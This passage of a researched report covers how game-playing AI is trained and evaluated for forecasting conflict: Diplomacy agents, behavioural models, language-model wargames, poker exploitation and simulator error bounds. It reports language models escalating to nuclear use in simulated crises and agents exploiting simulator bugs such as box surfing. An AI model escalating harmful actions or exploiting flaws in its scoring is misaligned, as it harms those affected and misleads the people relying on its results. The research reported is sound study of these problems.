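Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight for control of Europe. They all write their orders at the same time, and an order can support another player's attack or defence. A player who gets 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. If nobody does, each player's score is the square of its number of centres, divided by the sum of those squares for all players. Seven equal players would score 14.3% each. The scores always add up to 100%, but hardly anyone can win without help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal through their moves.

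Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games. On each turn, DORA collects promising orders for every player, uses its value estimates to score the positions they lead to, and computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn. It then trains its networks on the result, as AlphaZero does with the result of its search.

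"No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" reports that DORA, an agent trained by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on which agents it played with. One agent trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but one DORA also underperformed against six agents trained on human games. If DORA had simply been a weak player, the single human-trained agent should have done well against the six copies. The paper concludes that Diplomacy probably has several equilibria, and that self-play had found one that doesn't fit with human play.

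### Keeping self-play close to human play

One remedy is to penalise an agent for moving away from human behaviour. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, in which player i maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a))

The first term is the player's expected payoff when everyone follows the policies π. The anchor τᵢ is a policy learned by imitating human games. The sum over the player's actions a is zero when the player's policy equals the anchor and grows as the two move apart. DeepNash uses a similar penalty but keeps replacing its reference policy, whereas piKL's anchor stays fixed.

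The weight λ sets how much payoff a player will give up to stay close to the anchor. At λ = 0 the player considers only payoff, and at a very large λ the player copies the anchor. In between, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where τ(a) is the anchor's probability of action a and Q(a) is the action's payoff against the other players' current policies.

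Suppose that 80% of people choose channel A in the channel game, and both partners train with this anchor:

| λ | Stable probability of choosing A |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9%, or 0.02% |

At λ = 10, the partners hardly improve on human play. At λ = 1, they coordinate better, and the convention of choosing B is not stable. At λ = 0.1, they coordinate almost perfectly, but the penalty is too weak to rule out B. Training that starts from human play would still lead to A in this small game, but in a larger game it could drift to a convention that people don't use.

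Jacob and colleagues found that the right weight can also improve predictions of human moves. For chess players rated 1900 to 1999, an imitation model's first choice matched the actual move 53.2% of the time. Adding a search that stayed close to the model raised this to 54.3%, while a search that departed further from it lowered the figure to 52.4%. The improvement presumably came because strong players look ahead too. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as pure imitation and played much better.

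In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the penalty into self-play training. Their agent, Diplodocus, draws a different λ for each player when it computes an equilibrium, because some people stick to common habits and others calculate more. It then chooses its own orders with a low λ, which keeps them close to its best reply to the other players.

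The researchers organised 200 games, each with one agent and six people. The 62 participants ranged from beginners to experts. They knew that every game included an agent but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different sets of λ, each played 50 games. So did DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to play as well as possible against imitated humans. The ranks below cover the 43 people and agents with at least five games:

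| Player | Rank by Elo | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 points |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 points |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 points |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 points |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 points |

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer. DORA scored slightly less than an equal share, although it used the same kind of network and a similar training loop.

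Another agent began with networks trained on human games, then learned by ordinary self-play with no penalty for departing from human play. On about 630 human games kept out of training, its predictions of human orders got worse as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with the penalty, became much stronger while its predictions stayed accurate.

Meta's Cicero (2022) extended this approach to full Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. It used a version of piKL to predict the other players' moves and plan its own, and a language model to write messages that fitted the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

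### Forecasts of deals, alliances and deterrence

Many situations that planners care about have several stable outcomes. Suppose that two states bargain over revenue worth 100. Each makes one demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Any division of the 100 is an equilibrium. Three training runs might settle on 70/30, 50/50 and 30/70:

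| | Second side from run 1 demands 30 | Second side from run 2 demands 50 | Second side from run 3 demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side from run 1 demands 70 | Deal | No deal | No deal |
| First side from run 2 demands 50 | Deal | Deal | No deal |
| First side from run 3 demands 30 | Deal | Deal | Deal |

Each run predicts that the two sides are certain to reach a deal, and the first side gets an average of 50 across the three runs. In cross-play, half of the six mixed pairings end without a deal, and the first side's average falls to 18. A planner who consulted only run 1 would wrongly conclude that demanding 70 is safe.

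Alliances can also have more than one stable outcome, as in the three-player game above. In deterrence, two sides may avoid war under any of several understandings of which acts call for retaliation, but a crisis can start if each side follows a different one. In a market, rival firms may settle into high prices or a price war. A single self-play run can produce one of these outcomes as the forecast without showing that the others exist.

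Training several runs and pairing them is a useful check, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If two conventions are equally likely, four runs will all settle on the same one an eighth of the time. With eight runs, the probability is below 1%. But if one convention arises in 90% of runs, all eight will settle on it 43% of the time, and the planner will see no sign of the alternative.

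Runs may also agree because of a detail in the code they share. If the code breaks ties in favour of the first option on a list, every run may choose channel A. Wolski and colleagues checked whether such details matter for other-play. They trained agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 22 variants of the same program, then discarded the 11 variants that played poorly even with themselves. Among the rest, agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 points in cross-play, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85. In this test, which involved no people, repeated runs of one program were therefore a good substitute for separately written programs, at least for this game and method.

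Hu and colleagues' Hanabi experiment shows that agreement between agents can be weak evidence of how people will play. The self-play agent they chose for the human test was unusually compatible with other runs, scoring 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point. With people, it averaged 9.15. Some of that drop must reflect the players' skill, but the other-play agent did much better with the same people.

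People often coordinate using things that a simulator leaves out. In a puzzle from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having agreed on a place, and many succeed by picking a famous landmark. Two armies might stop at a river or an old border for the same reason. An agent trained from scratch treats these as map squares that are easier or harder to cross. Human-regularized training can teach an agent such habits if there are enough records of people in similar situations. The chess models that Jacob and colleagues used had learned from about 10 million games each, but no comparable archive exists for naval blockades or nuclear crises.

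## Predicting how people will play

Planners want records of human play because they need to predict a particular opponent, who may play far from equilibrium, whereas self-play in a two-player zero-sum game is used to find a policy that is safe against any opponent.

In the North/South game, the attacker's safe policy is to go North 30% of the time, which guarantees a success probability of 0.48. Suppose the real defender guards North 90% of the time. Attacking South then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57. The safe policy still gets only 0.48, and the equilibrium forecast that the defender guards North 60% of the time is wrong. To get 0.57, the attacker needs a model of this defender, and more self-play won't provide one.

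The model's forecast doesn't have to be exact. Attacking South beats the safe policy whenever the defender guards North more than 60% of the time, so a forecast of 75% would lead to the same choice as the true rate of 90%.

### Noisy choices and limited foresight

Behavioural economists have two main ways of modelling players who fall short of equilibrium. Quantal response assumes that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. In its usual form, a player chooses action a with probability

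P(a) = exp(β u(a)) / Σ exp(β u(b))

Here u(a) is the payoff the player expects from action a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very large β the player nearly always picks the best one. The piKL rule from the previous section reduces to this formula when its anchor is uniform and its λ equals 1/β.

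Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin. The attack succeeds with probability 0.4 if the defender guards North and 0.6 if the defender guards South, so guarding North lowers the probability by 0.2. A defender with β = 5 guards North 73% of the time, and one with β = 20 guards it 98% of the time. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995. In this equilibrium, both sides make such errors, and each responds to the other's error-prone policy. With β = 5 for both sides, the attacker goes North about 43% of the time and the defender guards North about 66% of the time, compared with 30% and 60% in the ordinary equilibrium.

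Level-k models assume instead that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best response to level 1, and so on:

| Level | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tosses a coin | Tosses a coin |
| 1 | Goes North | Guards North |
| 2 | Goes South | Guards North |
| 3 | Goes South | Guards South |

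If 20% of defenders are at level 0, 40% at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 10% at level 3, they guard North 80% of the time overall. An attack in the South would then succeed with probability 0.54.

Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) gives the best-known evidence for these levels of reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. In equilibrium everyone picks 0. Someone who expects random guesses, which average 50, picks 33, and someone who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22. In Nagel's first round the average was about 37, so anyone who picked 0 would have lost.

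James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown compared the models in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2017), using ten sets of published experiments. They fitted each model to part of the data and scored its predictions on the rest. Quantal level-k, which combines limited foresight with noisy choices, was the best of the established models and predicted people's behavior much better than Nash equilibrium did. But its fitted parameters often made little sense as descriptions of how people reason, which suggests that its accuracy may not come from modeling that reasoning correctly. Wright and Leyton-Brown then built a simpler variant that predicted even better.

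Neural networks now predict play more accurately than these formulas. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analyses more than 90,000 human choices in over 2,400 two-player games. A network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading behavioural theories did. An interpretable version of the network showed that people's ability to choose well and to anticipate others depended on how complex the game was. A value of β estimated in simple games is therefore unlikely to fit a complicated one. *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than most specialised models did, but most of the experiments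 weren't contests between people.

This evidence comes mostly from people playing unfamiliar games for the first time, with little at stake. Equilibrium predictions are more accurate when the players are practised. In *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003), Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied 1,417 penalty kicks in professional football, which resemble the North/South game, and found that kickers and goalkeepers mixed left and right much as equilibrium predicts. A general facing a new kind of crisis has expertise but hasn't practised that situation, so neither body of evidence clearly applies.

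### Predicting a chess player's next move

Chess has enough data for a model to imitate people directly, without a theory of how they reason. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) built Maia, a set of nine neural networks for rating bands from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from about 12 million online games by people in its band. Maia uses an architecture like AlphaZero's, but it is trained to match the human move, whether or not that move was good.

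When predicting players near its own level, a Maia network's first choice matched the human move about half the time. Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, matched roughly a third to two-fifths of moves. Leela, a self-play engine like AlphaZero, did somewhat better than Stockfish but worse than Maia. Weaker versions of Stockfish and Leela didn't close the gap, because a handicapped engine doesn't make the mistakes a person would make.

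Later models predict moves better but are still often wrong. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with a single model that takes both players' ratings into account, and was slightly more accurate. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, which also learned how long people think and when they resign. Allie matched about 56% of human moves, which is impressive when a typical position has about 30 legal ones. But if each prediction were right 56% of the time independently of the others, a planner who needed the next five moves to be right would get all five only about 6% of the time.

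For wars and diplomatic crises, which have no such archive, researchers have to work with small numbers of cases that differ in most respects.

### Forecasting real conflicts

In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested three forecasting methods on six real conflicts, which he disguised. They included a pay dispute in American football and a protest by Dutch artists who had occupied a museum. Forecasters read a short description of a conflict and picked the outcome from a list. Some were game theorists, and others used unaided judgement. A third group, mostly students, played the parties in each conflict, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast.

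| Method | Forecasts | Correct, averaged over the six conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 158 | 64% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |

Unaided judgement did no better in this test than random guessing, which would have been right about 28% of the time. The game theorists did a little better, and students who knew no game theory did much better than either by acting out the situation.

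The result prompted a debate in the journal that published it. The game theorists had only short written descriptions, so the test measured their judgement more than the predictions of a fully specified and solved game. The role-players also put more effort into each forecast. The 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts, few of which resembled a military campaign, and a different six might have given a different gap.

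Green and his frequent co-author, J. Scott Armstrong, answered some of these objections. In a 2005 follow-up with eight conflicts, Green found that role-play was right 62% of the time and game theorists just under a third of the time. Green and Armstrong (2007) then collected 106 forecasts from experts on the kinds of conflict involved. The experts were right 32% of the time and novices 29%. *Role Thinking* (2011) tested whether role-play helps merely by making people consider the other side's point of view. Forecasters imagined themselves in each party's position without acting it out. Over nine conflicts, naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and other students 33%, while groups that actually interacted were right 60% of the time.

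The pattern has held up across several tests, though most involved the same researchers and overlapping sets of conflicts. It matters for self-play because role-play is also a kind of simulation. Role-players bring human habits and emotions without anyone having to write them down, whereas a self-play agent has only the payoffs its programmer gave it.

The most famous claim for formal prediction comes from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita. His models start from expert estimates of each party's preferred outcome on a scale, its power, and how much it cares about the issue in dispute. Each party's weight is its power multiplied by its concern. Suppose three parties want outcomes of 20, 60 and 90 and have weights of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.27. The weighted median, the point with no more than half the total weight on either side of it, is 60. His older model then simulates rounds in which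 parties challenge one another, and some give way, until the positions settle.

Bueno de Mesquita has often cited an accuracy of about 90%, which comes from an evaluation by Stanley Feder, an analyst at the CIA. The agency used a version of the model in the 1980s. But the agency's conventional forecasts also scored well in Feder's comparison. The model was more precise, hitting what Feder called the bull's-eye about twice as often. A high hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. Outsiders also can't score much of the model's record, because it comes from classified or commercial work.

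*The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues, 2006) reports a more open test. The researchers asked experts to rate each party's position, power and level of concern on 162 disputed points in European legislation, then compared the predictions of many models with what the EU adopted. A simple compromise model, which takes a weighted average of everyone's position (about 52 in the example above), beat Bueno de Mesquita's challenge model. However, some of the researchers had developed rival models, and EU negotiators have a strong habit of compromise, so an average may do less well in a coup or a war. Bueno de Mesquita later published a new model and reported that it did better than the old one on the same European data. The inventor's own test is weaker evidence than an independent one, but others can check it.

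### Language models in the players' seats

Role-play requires people, who are expensive and hard to schedule. Several researchers have used language models as players instead, because the models are cheap and are trained on a vast amount of human writing. To find out whether the models behave as people would, the researchers also need people to play the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared human experts with AI models in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then chose a response after learning that the weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese maritime militia. Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulated teams of experts in the same game,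 with 80 games for each set-up.

The researchers compared how often human and simulated teams chose each of the 21 possible actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts may make the models look better than they are, because 48 human teams are too few to reveal small differences. The newer models matched fewer actions than the oldest one, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better predictor. All three models are now old, and the result doesn't show how current ones would compare.

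Some of the mismatches would matter in a forecast. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the President's priorities, among them avoiding escalation, in the instructions. The models also tended to turn aggressive after a cautious start more often than people did. Human teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move had a 65% chance of choosing aggressive ones in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

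The simulated experts were nearly interchangeable. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to argue. Lamparth and colleagues then described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist", or every member as an "aggressive sociopath", and found no significant difference in the actions chosen. These models would therefore not have helped a planner predict how a reckless commander would act differently from a cautious one.

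*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, rather than people, to play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models saw verbal descriptions of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full strategic nuclear war.

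The average forecast error was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. On this scale, major conventional operations are at 80 and nuclear posturing is at 175, so even the better forecasters were off by about that distance on average. The worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one deadline game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint and predicted an all-out conventional effort. GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign, and a random accident in the simulation then turned it into full strategic war. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the change.

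News coverage focused on a figure of 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for threats of nuclear strikes. In Payne's paper, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The models' own rates of tactical nuclear use were 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. The share of games in which at least one side used such weapons is higher, and Payne puts it at "almost all" in a shorter summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026). No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

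Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games give data about language models, not about people. Analysts use wargames to study how people decide under pressure, so replacing the people removes what is being studied. Panda and Reddie suggest that the escalation comes from the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts are missing from the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it.

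In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the players' goals cause the escalation instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players defused the crisis, and did so again in a second version that gave one state, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In a third version, Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson's players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. With only a few runs of each version and no human players, League and Dawson say they can't tell which explanation is right. This is a problem for forecasters, because one sentence about goals can change the prediction from a settlement to a nuclear war.

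The most realistic set-up so far put people on one side only. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries responded to a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. An off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. Its instructions listed Russian priorities, weighted institutions such as the security services, and included a penalty for escalation. No human played Russia for comparison, so the evaluation rests on the opinions of the attachés and four outside experts on Russia.

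The participants found much of the model's behaviour recognisable. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage. These moves divided the attachés over whether to press on. But the experts thought the simulated Russia was too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat, and it escalated in small steps almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes part of this to the escalation penalty, which encouraged caution. If so, the instructions also partly explain the model's preference for pressure short of war, which the participants found realistic.

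The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one. An attaché spotted the second error during play. Errors about what a Russian leader wants would be much harder to spot, because no one at the table could look up the answer.

A single game with expert reviewers can show that a language model is a useful sparring partner, but not how often its predictions are right. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly favours such systems for helping people think about escalation. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, is more sceptical and points out that human players bring grudges and forget things, as real decision-makers do. Both positions are compatible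 with the evidence, since provoking thought doesn't require an accurate forecast. A planner who wants an accurate forecast would need something like Green's test, with current models playing disguised real conflicts that have known outcomes and that the models can't recognise from their training data.

### Exploiting a weak opponent

An accurate model of the opponent helps only if the agent uses it. Most strong poker programs play close to equilibrium and treat every hand as if it were the first, so they ignore evidence that an opponent bluffs too much. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) describes an agent that reads the full record of earlier hands against the same opponent before it acts. The agent trained against its own past versions, a league of strong agents, and a set of hand-written weak players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds.

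The researchers tested it on two very small forms of poker, Kuhn (three cards) and Leduc (six cards). To measure how much the record of earlier hands contributed, they also tested the same trained agent with the record hidden. The figures are average winnings per hand, in units of the standard minimum bet:

| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, weak players from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
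| Leduc, new weak players | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, weak players from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new weak players | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc, about half of the winnings came from adapting to the opponent, and the agent adapted just as well to opponents it had never played. The averages cover eight training runs, so a single lucky run can't explain them. However, none of the new opponents was a person. They were variations on familiar types, and nearly all followed fixed rules.

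The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium opponent, which suggests that it is generally competent but doesn't prove that it is safe from exploitation. An agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable itself. Testing it against the equilibrium policy may not reveal this weakness, just as playing against the equilibrium defender doesn't reveal the weakness of an attacker who always goes South.

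The cost is easy to calculate in the North/South game. Suppose the attacker believes that the defender guards North 90% of the time:

| Attacker goes North | Success if the belief is right | Success in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 15% of the time | 0.525 | 0.39 |
| Never | 0.57 | 0.30 |

For each point the attacker gains if the belief is right, they lose two in the worst case, where the defender always guards South. An attacker who thinks these are the only two possibilities should exploit the defender only if the belief is more than two-thirds likely to be right. At exactly two-thirds, always going South succeeds with probability 2/3 × 0.57 + 1/3 × 0.30 = 0.48, the same as the safe policy.

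Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) turned this idea into a method for large games in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*. Their program assumes that the opponent follows the model with some fixed probability and is otherwise free to play the most damaging reply. In poker, they found that giving up a small part of the winnings against the modelled opponent could make the program much less exploitable. Programs that plan patrols against poachers and smugglers must make the same trade-off, and they often model the opponent with quantal response. A later section reports their results in the field.

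The planner still has to decide how far to trust the model. If a defender has guarded North in nine of the last ten operations, that could be a lasting habit or chance, since a defender at equilibrium would guard North at least nine times in ten about 5% of the time. Mistaking chance for habit does no harm here, because going South still gets 0.48 against the equilibrium defender. The greater danger is an opponent whose behaviour changes when the stakes rise, as GPT-5.2's did in the game against Gemini, and a record of small operations is little help in predicting that change.

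## Errors in the simulator and in the goals it scores

A forecast will be unreliable if the simulator gets the battle wrong, even if its model of the opponent is perfect. A commander who knows which road the enemy will guard still needs the right numbers in the North/South table. A wrong number there affects a single decision, but a simulated campaign may run for hundreds of steps, and each step can add a small error.

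### How small errors add up

The standard result on this is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It compares a real environment with a simulator that has the same situations and actions, and it limits how far the value of a policy in one can differ from its value in the other. It uses these symbols:

- V and V̂ are the policy's expected total payoffs in the real environment and in the simulator.
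- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later payoffs. A payoff t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value.
- ε_R is the largest error in the expected payoff of any single step, where payoffs run from 0 to 1.
- ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of what happens next. To find it, take a situation, add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next situation, and repeat for all situations. The largest sum is ε_T.

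Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the usual form of the lemma as

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total payoff and roughly the number of steps that matter. The effect of payoff errors on the total therefore grows in proportion to the length of the game. The effect of probability errors can grow with the square of that length, because an error at one step affects every payoff after it.

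For long games this bound is too loose to be useful. It allows a new slice of probability to be wrong at every step, until the slices add up to more than 100%. Lobel and Parr correct the double counting and get

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With γ = 0.999, ε_T = 0.002 and no error in the payoffs, the largest possible total is 1,000 points. The old bound allows an error of 999 points, and the new one allows 500.

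The calculation is simpler in a game that ends in a win or a loss after a fixed number of steps. Let δ be half of ε_T, which is the total variation distance, or the largest gap between the real and simulated probabilities of any event at a single step. At each step, the real and simulated distributions share at least 1 − δ of their probability. After H steps they share at least (1 − δ)ᴴ, so the two win probabilities can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ. If δ is 0.001 and the game lasts 200 steps, the limit is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percentage points.

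| Largest error per step (δ) | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 10 points |
| 0.001 | 5 points | 18 points | 63 points |
| 0.01 | 39 points | 87 points | Over 99 points |

A forecast reaches these limits only under special conditions. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound cannot be improved by constructing an example that meets it. In one version of the example, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, each step also has a small chance of leading to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. All the errors are in the same direction, and nothing that happens later can undo them. A military equivalent is a plan that always succeeds in the simulator but in reality has a 0.1% chance of failing beyond repair at each of 200 steps. Its real chance of success is 82%. If the simulated chance were 50%, the same hidden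 risk would reduce it to 41%, a fall of only 9 percentage points.

Errors do much less harm when a side can recover from setbacks. For example, a battle might consist of 200 exchanges, with victory going to the side that wins more of them. If the simulator gives Blue a 50% chance in each exchange and the real chance is 50.1%, every error understates Blue's chances, but Blue's real chance of winning the battle is only about 1.1 percentage points higher than the simulator predicts. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, most would cancel and the prediction would typically be off by less than 0.1 percentage points.

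Analysts can't calculate ε_T for a real war, because they would need to know the true probabilities. They can still use the lemma to calculate how much precision a guarantee requires. To guarantee a win probability to within 5 percentage points over 200 steps, every step has to be accurate to within about 0.026 percentage points.

Lobel and Parr show that when a planner uses the simulator to choose a policy, the chosen policy can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the error bound for evaluating a single policy. This is because the simulator may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one. In the 200-step example, the shortfall could reach 36 points.

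### Why trained agents find the errors

The lemma assumes that the errors are small in every situation and for every policy. Tests on typical battles can't establish this, because training may lead an agent into unusual ones.

The same simulator can predict a scripted force's success rate accurately and a trained agent's very badly. In a hypothetical simulator with 100 approaches to a target, 99 succeed 60% of the time, as they do in reality. The last one succeeds 95% of the time in the simulator but only 30% in reality. A scripted force that picks an approach at random uses the flawed one in an average of 1 in 100 attacks, so its forecast success rate is only 0.65 percentage points too high. A trained agent learns to use the flawed approach every time, so its forecast is 65 points too high, and its real success rate is half what any other approach would have given.

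*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes this happening at OpenAI in a game of hide-and-seek. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The hiders had a head start to prepare.

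After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. Ten million games later, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and a box that the agent is holding moves with it.

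The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter, a defence that is useful only in the simulator. Small teams often had too little time to lock all the boxes. An error in the simulator can distort the advice to both sides, because one side learns to exploit it and the other learns to prepare for an attack that can't happen in reality.

Besides box surfing, Baker and colleagues mention hiders that fled the arena behind a shield of boxes. The technology site Packt Hub describes hiders that exploited the contact physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves into the air.

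Anyone who watches a video of these games can see that something is wrong. It would be harder to notice that a military simulator overrates a missile's hit probability by five percentage points, because the agent would fire more missiles and its tactics would look normal. Long training without strange results is also weak evidence that a simulator is accurate, since box surfing appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. Developers can use agents to find bugs, then fix the simulator and train again, but as with the defences of KataGo, each fix removes only the flaw they found.

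### Actions that exist only in the simulator

Some simulators are wrong about what a force can do. Chance and colleagues ran their air mission in RET, a simulator that leaves out fatigue, morale, maintenance and fuel. Their trained Red aircraft learned to wait at the edge of Blue's air-defence range until the whole group could attack together, and received only a small time penalty for waiting. Real aircraft might have had enough fuel to do this in a one-hour mission, but RET can't be used to check.

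The harm from such an error depends on what the defender knows. In the North/South game, suppose that the bridge on the northern road can't carry the attacker's tanks, so the attacker has to go South every time. If the defender still guards North 60% of the time, the attack succeeds with probability 0.48, as forecast. If the defender learns about the bridge and always guards South, the probability falls to 0.30.

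Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, tested what happens to self-play agents when some of their actions vanish. An adversary program learned which action to remove in each situation so as to hurt one player as much as possible. The player could choose only among the remaining actions and didn't know about the adversary. In Leduc poker, where a player can lose at most 13 units in a hand, Kujur compared different times for removing the actions:

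| When the actions were missing | Average result per hand |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Only in the test, after normal training | −0.58 ± 0.18 |
| During further training and in the test | −2.65 ± 0.30 |
| During all training and in the test | −2.71 ± 0.26 |

The test-only result most closely matches the case of a planner who discovers too late that an option doesn't exist. More training with the reduced set of actions made the player's results worse, probably because the opponent was also learning and, like the defender who hears about the bridge, found out how to exploit a player with fewer options.

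Which actions are missing also matters a great deal. When Kujur removed actions in randomly chosen Leduc situations, the player lost 1.03 units per hand, compared with 2.32 when the adversary chose the same number of situations. In a small chase game on a grid, removing the move "up" everywhere did not hurt the fleeing player, who went around, but targeted removal lowered that player's average result from +0.70 to −0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1. A simulator builder's oversights are presumably more like the random removals, but an enemy who jams radios or destroys bridges chooses the time and place deliberately.

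Practising with random removals didn't solve the problem. One version reduced the average loss from 2.45 to 1.82 units, with wide margins of error, and another didn't help. The results come from one author's tests on small games with at most five actions, so the sizes of the losses won't carry over to a military simulator.

### Scoring the wrong goal

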